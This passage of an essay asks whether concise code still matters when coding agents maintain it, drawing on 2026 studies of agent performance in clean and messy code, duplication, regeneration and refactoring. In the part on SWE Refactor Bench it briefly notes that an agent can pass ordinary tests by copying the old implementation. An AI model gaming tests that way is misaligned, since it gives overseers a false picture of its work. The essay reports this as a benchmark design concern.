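A better split gives each pull request a result that someone can use. The first could add reminders for every overdue invoice, with tests, and the second could keep the job running when one address fails. Even without the second, the shop would have working reminders. If a design needs several parts, the team can agree on a short plan first and link to it from each pull request.

Some evidence suggests that people don't automatically game such numbers. The goal at He and colleagues' company counted pull requests, which gave developers a reason to split their work into tiny pieces, but the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. This evidence applies only partly to a size limit, because a limit stops a large change from merging until someone splits it, while the company's goal just rewarded a higher count.

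The objection is a good argument against a strict limit, but a team can still use the number to prompt a conversation. If its reviewers read about 300 lines an hour and can give most changes half an hour, then a pull request above 150 lines should come with an explanation or an agreed design. The count should leave out generated files and identical renames, since changing one name in 200 places is a single decision. The team should count tests separately, or authors will write fewer of them to keep the count down. When a 400-line change is one piece of work, its author can explain why in a sentence and ask a colleague to set aside an hour and a half to review it.

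## Whether small code still matters when agents maintain it

Much of the case for small code assumes that a person will have to read it later. Several programmers now argue, roughly, that if agents will do most of that reading, a reviewer who spends an hour cutting 400 lines to 30 may be wasting the hour.

### The case for letting code grow

Ball, who writes a newsletter about programming with agents, disliked a colleague's choice of UUIDs, long random identifiers that mean nothing to a human reader. He gave in when he realised that agents would read far more of them than he would. "I had an aesthetic objection to something I'll barely see," he wrote. The same reasoning could apply to a long function or a clumsy name.

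Duplication may even have an advantage. In an online discussion of the HTTP header example, one commenter imagined a server with many endpoints (addresses that other programs can call), each with its own copy of a function that fetches data. An agent could fix one copy without breaking the other endpoints, or make the same change to every copy when told to. The commenter didn't recommend this yet, because people still have to read the code, but expected that to change soon. Another commenter was sure that "don't repeat yourself" no longer matters.

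A third commenter suggested that agentic coding works today because people can regenerate a program from scratch, so new defects don't pile up on old ones. Better models may also clean up the problems today's models leave behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic also found that 8.6 per cent of tasks in the Claude Code data it studied fixed minor annoyances that people say they would usually put off, for example by refactoring code to make it easier to maintain.

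### The same tasks in clean and messy code

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tests whether agents do equally well in clean and messy versions of the same program. It uses six pairs of repositories. Both versions in a pair behave the same way and have the same architecture, but one breaks far more of SonarQube's rules. Agents created three of the pairs by degrading clean code (duplicating logic, merging helper functions into their callers and adding dead code) and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

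| Clean version compared with messy | All 33 tasks | 14 tasks across several modules | 13 tasks in one complex function or class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | −0.9 points | −2.6 points | +0.1 points |
| Input tokens | −7.1% | −10.7% | +1.8% |
| Returns to files already edited | −34% | −51% | −20% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. The messy code made the work slightly more expensive, but the agent could still finish it and passed about 92 per cent of the tests with or without the mess.

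The type of clean-up mattered. In one Java project, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could find the right helper with a text search, and one task took 35 per cent fewer input tokens. In another project, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and one task took 8 per cent more. An increase that small could be chance, because the highest token count in ten identical runs was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

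Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and tasks themselves. A bigger limitation here is that the messy version was longer in only two of the six pairs, and by at most about a fifth. The experiment tests tidiness more than size, so it can't show what happens when a program is twice as long as it needs to be.

Other studies come closer to testing size and clutter:

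- Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. CodeHealth is a maintainability score from 1 to 10. Each extra point went with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens, which works out to 22 to 35 per cent between a typical unhealthy pull request and a typical healthy one. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for file size, so long files probably explain much of the cost.
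- Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote the code for 54 tasks without changing its behaviour. Some rewrites added unused functions named after words in the bug report. Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, but the fall was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Token cost rose by up to 23 per cent. Some of the rewrites were stranger than anything an agent would normally write.
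- Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, added irrelevant material to a Python project. Agents succeeded in four of six runs on the lean version and five of six when the extra material was in separate documents. When it was code inside files they had to edit, they succeeded in only three of twelve. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but they suggest that excess in a busy file does the most harm.

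Stronger models may be less sensitive to poor code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor short Python solutions to contest problems. Five medium-sized models broke code that the CodeHealth score rated healthy 15 to 30 per cent less often than code it rated unhealthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference, and Claude Code broke about 5 per cent of each kind. However, Claude Code mostly renamed variables and changed formatting, which is fairly unlikely to break code. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score.

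Saving tokens is a weak reason to pay a person to tidy code. If an agent's task costs $2 and half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $30, a 7 per cent saving is 14 cents a task, and half an hour of tidying would pay for itself only after more than 200 tasks. The choice of model can make a much larger difference. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens for work that Claude Opus finished with 0.46 million, although the two models' tokens are priced differently. The main reasons to keep code small must therefore be to reduce mistakes and save people's time.

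### When agents build on their own changes

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether agents' code causes later mistakes. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. In this table, success means passing the tests for the new task and for all earlier ones:

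| Agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9 per cent is low partly because a run that inherits a failure counts as a success only if the agent repairs it. But agents also did worse on the new task alone, by 7.6 points when they inherited a failure and 5.6 points overall. When their earlier work passed its tests, they had no measurable disadvantage. On tasks they completed from both starting points, they used only about 3 per cent more tokens when working from their own code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' debt is mainly broken behaviour, and that a team should protect its tests instead of reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift.

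This is the best evidence against spending much effort on small code, but it covers small projects and short histories. Half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, which an agent can read in full, and three changes leave little time for bloat to build up as it did in SlopCodeBench. Code that passes its tests can also be a poor starting point for later changes, as Patel and colleagues' follow-up tasks showed.

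One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how tests can miss a problem. A project needed to run on Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`:

```python
xrange = range             # developer: one line makes the old name work in the whole file
for i in range(6): ...     # agent: replace the old name only where this task needs it
```

Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code used `xrange` again, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task then failed in the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair, since the developers wrote the later code to fit their own solution. But similar failures can happen whenever one contributor relies on a rule that another has followed in only some places.

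### Hidden links and forgotten copies

James Koppel, who teaches software design and sells a refactoring agent, calls this kind of problem hidden coupling: two pieces of code have to change together, but no compile error appears when somebody changes only one. He argues that removing this coupling is becoming more important, because agents create it faster than they can read and think through a large codebase. He reports that one of his contractors moved to a company with worse code and found Claude Code far less effective there.

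Other programmers report similar experiences. In *Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare*, Bingmann (2026) argues that changing existing code with AI is much harder than writing new code because every call and shared data structure creates a dependency. In *Agentic Engineering*, a maintainer of the web framework TurboGears2 logged the size, time and quality of each pull request made with an agent. The maintainer reports that the existing codebase affected quality far more than the difficulty of the feature did, but rated the quality personally and gives no totals. These accounts are testimony, and Koppel has a product to sell, but they come from work on larger and older programs than most experiments use.

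The essay's author also disagrees with the usual idea of readable code. After replacing a chain of "if" statements with denser Python, the author found that agents handled the result better in later changes, even though beginners might find it harder to read. If that holds generally, the smallest code for an agent won't always be the clearest for a person.

The argument for duplication assumes that an agent told to change every copy will find and change them all. If an agent had, for illustration, a 95 per cent chance of correctly updating each copy, independently of the others, its chance of getting four copies right would be 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. Agents do leave shared changes half finished. *WideSWE* (2026) tests requests that affect several repositories. In 48 of one agent's 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests for the new behaviour while another did not. *Beyond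 Accuracy* (2025) describes a bug that required edits in three files, and none of the agents it tested changed all three. Neither study tests edits to duplicated code within one project, where a text search may find the copies more easily.

If a team wants to keep separate copies that must agree, it can write a test that compares them:

```python
for n in (0, 12500, -500):
    assert email_amount(n) == invoice_amount(n)
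```

The copies still take up space, but an agent that changes only one of them will now fail a test. Copies that are free to differ, like the rules for deleting labels and comments, don't need such a test.

### Regenerating code and cleaning it up later

Regenerating a program requires a description of everything it must keep doing. Tests provide part of that description, but the rest may exist only in the old code.

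*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could move 20 whole repositories to different technology. Only 28 of 520 runs passed every stage, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution. Agents averaged 31.4 points out of 100 for replacing build tools and 5.6 for rewriting a program in another language. The benchmark also checks that the migration happened, because an agent can pass ordinary tests by copying the old implementation. Regenerating a 200-line module in the same language is much easier, so these results are mainly evidence against plans to replace a whole system.

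Cleaning up existing code has had mixed results. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) gave a leading agent CodeScene's feedback and a fixed budget to improve five repositories. The most improved repository went from a CodeHealth score of 3.88 to 5.64, still below where the other four started. The paper also cites a report by Adam Tornhill of CodeScene about a 300,000-line codebase that went from 5.6 to 10. Large improvements are therefore possible, and better models may make them routine. Until then, a team that postpones the clean-up has to work around the excess code.

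### Anthropic's claim that Claude's code matches people's

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says good code has to work and has to let another engineer understand it and build on it. It says there "isn't full consensus" among Anthropic's staff on the second requirement. Many believe Claude's code was still worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and is now "roughly at parity". A summary line on the same page states the parity as fact and omits the disagreement.

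The judges work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company doesn't say how many of them hold this view or how they compared the code. For the first requirement, it cites success rates that a Claude model assigned. Engineers who build on this code every day are well placed to notice problems, but they know who wrote it and have an interest in the answer. METR used maintainers from outside the AI companies and also had them judge human-written reference patches. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, which shows why a verdict on AI code needs a human baseline. Anthropic could hide the author of each change and ask engineers which version they would rather extend, though even a tie would not show whether both versions were larger than necessary.

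Other estimates depend on this claim. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output there, assuming each line is as good and concise as before 2025. If the same feature now takes twice as many lines, the eightfold rise in code means only a fourfold rise in features. Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that some colleagues disagree.

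People also remain responsible for code they no longer write. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Heander and colleagues cite Margaret-Anne Storey, who distinguishes technical debt from cognitive debt, a gap in a team's shared understanding. An agent can find a bug in a payment system, but a person still has to decide whether to stop taking payments. A smaller system is easier to understand in a hurry, though none of the experiments on clean and messy code measured this benefit.

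### How much simplicity is worth paying for

Simplicity hardly matters in a throwaway script, such as one that renames 300 product photos once. The developer should run it on a copy of the photos, check the result and delete the script. Simplicity starts to matter if someone runs the script again next month or another program starts to depend on it. The script then needs a short review, or a new version with tests.

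An isolated module is worth a few minutes of simplification, mostly of its interface. If part of the shop's program takes an order and returns a PDF invoice, a small interface and good tests matter more than cutting 50 surplus lines inside, because an agent can rewrite the inside later. The team can check this by having an agent regenerate the module once from its description and tests. If the new version works for real orders, the extra lines did little harm. The module isn't isolated if fixing it keeps requiring changes elsewhere, and it then needs more care.

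Shared code, such as the part of the shop that stores orders and calculates totals, justifies a design sketch, a search for duplicates and a full human review, even if they take an hour or two. Many later changes will depend on this code, and one hidden link can affect all of them. To test whether the effort is worthwhile, a team can make a simplified copy and give an agent the same ten past tasks on both versions, several times each. It should then compare the tests passed, the tokens used and the human review time. If the versions do equally well, and bugs in the shared code don't become more common over the next few months, the team can spend less time simplifying it.

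In safety-critical code, such as an insulin pump's dose calculation, simplicity can be worth days of work. Somebody should be able to explain every branch and show a test for it. A second, independent check of the dose may be essential even though it repeats a calculation. A model's higher score on coding benchmarks wouldn't justify relaxing this standard. A computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification would reduce the need to read the implementation, but people would still have to read the specification, so it would have to be short and clear.
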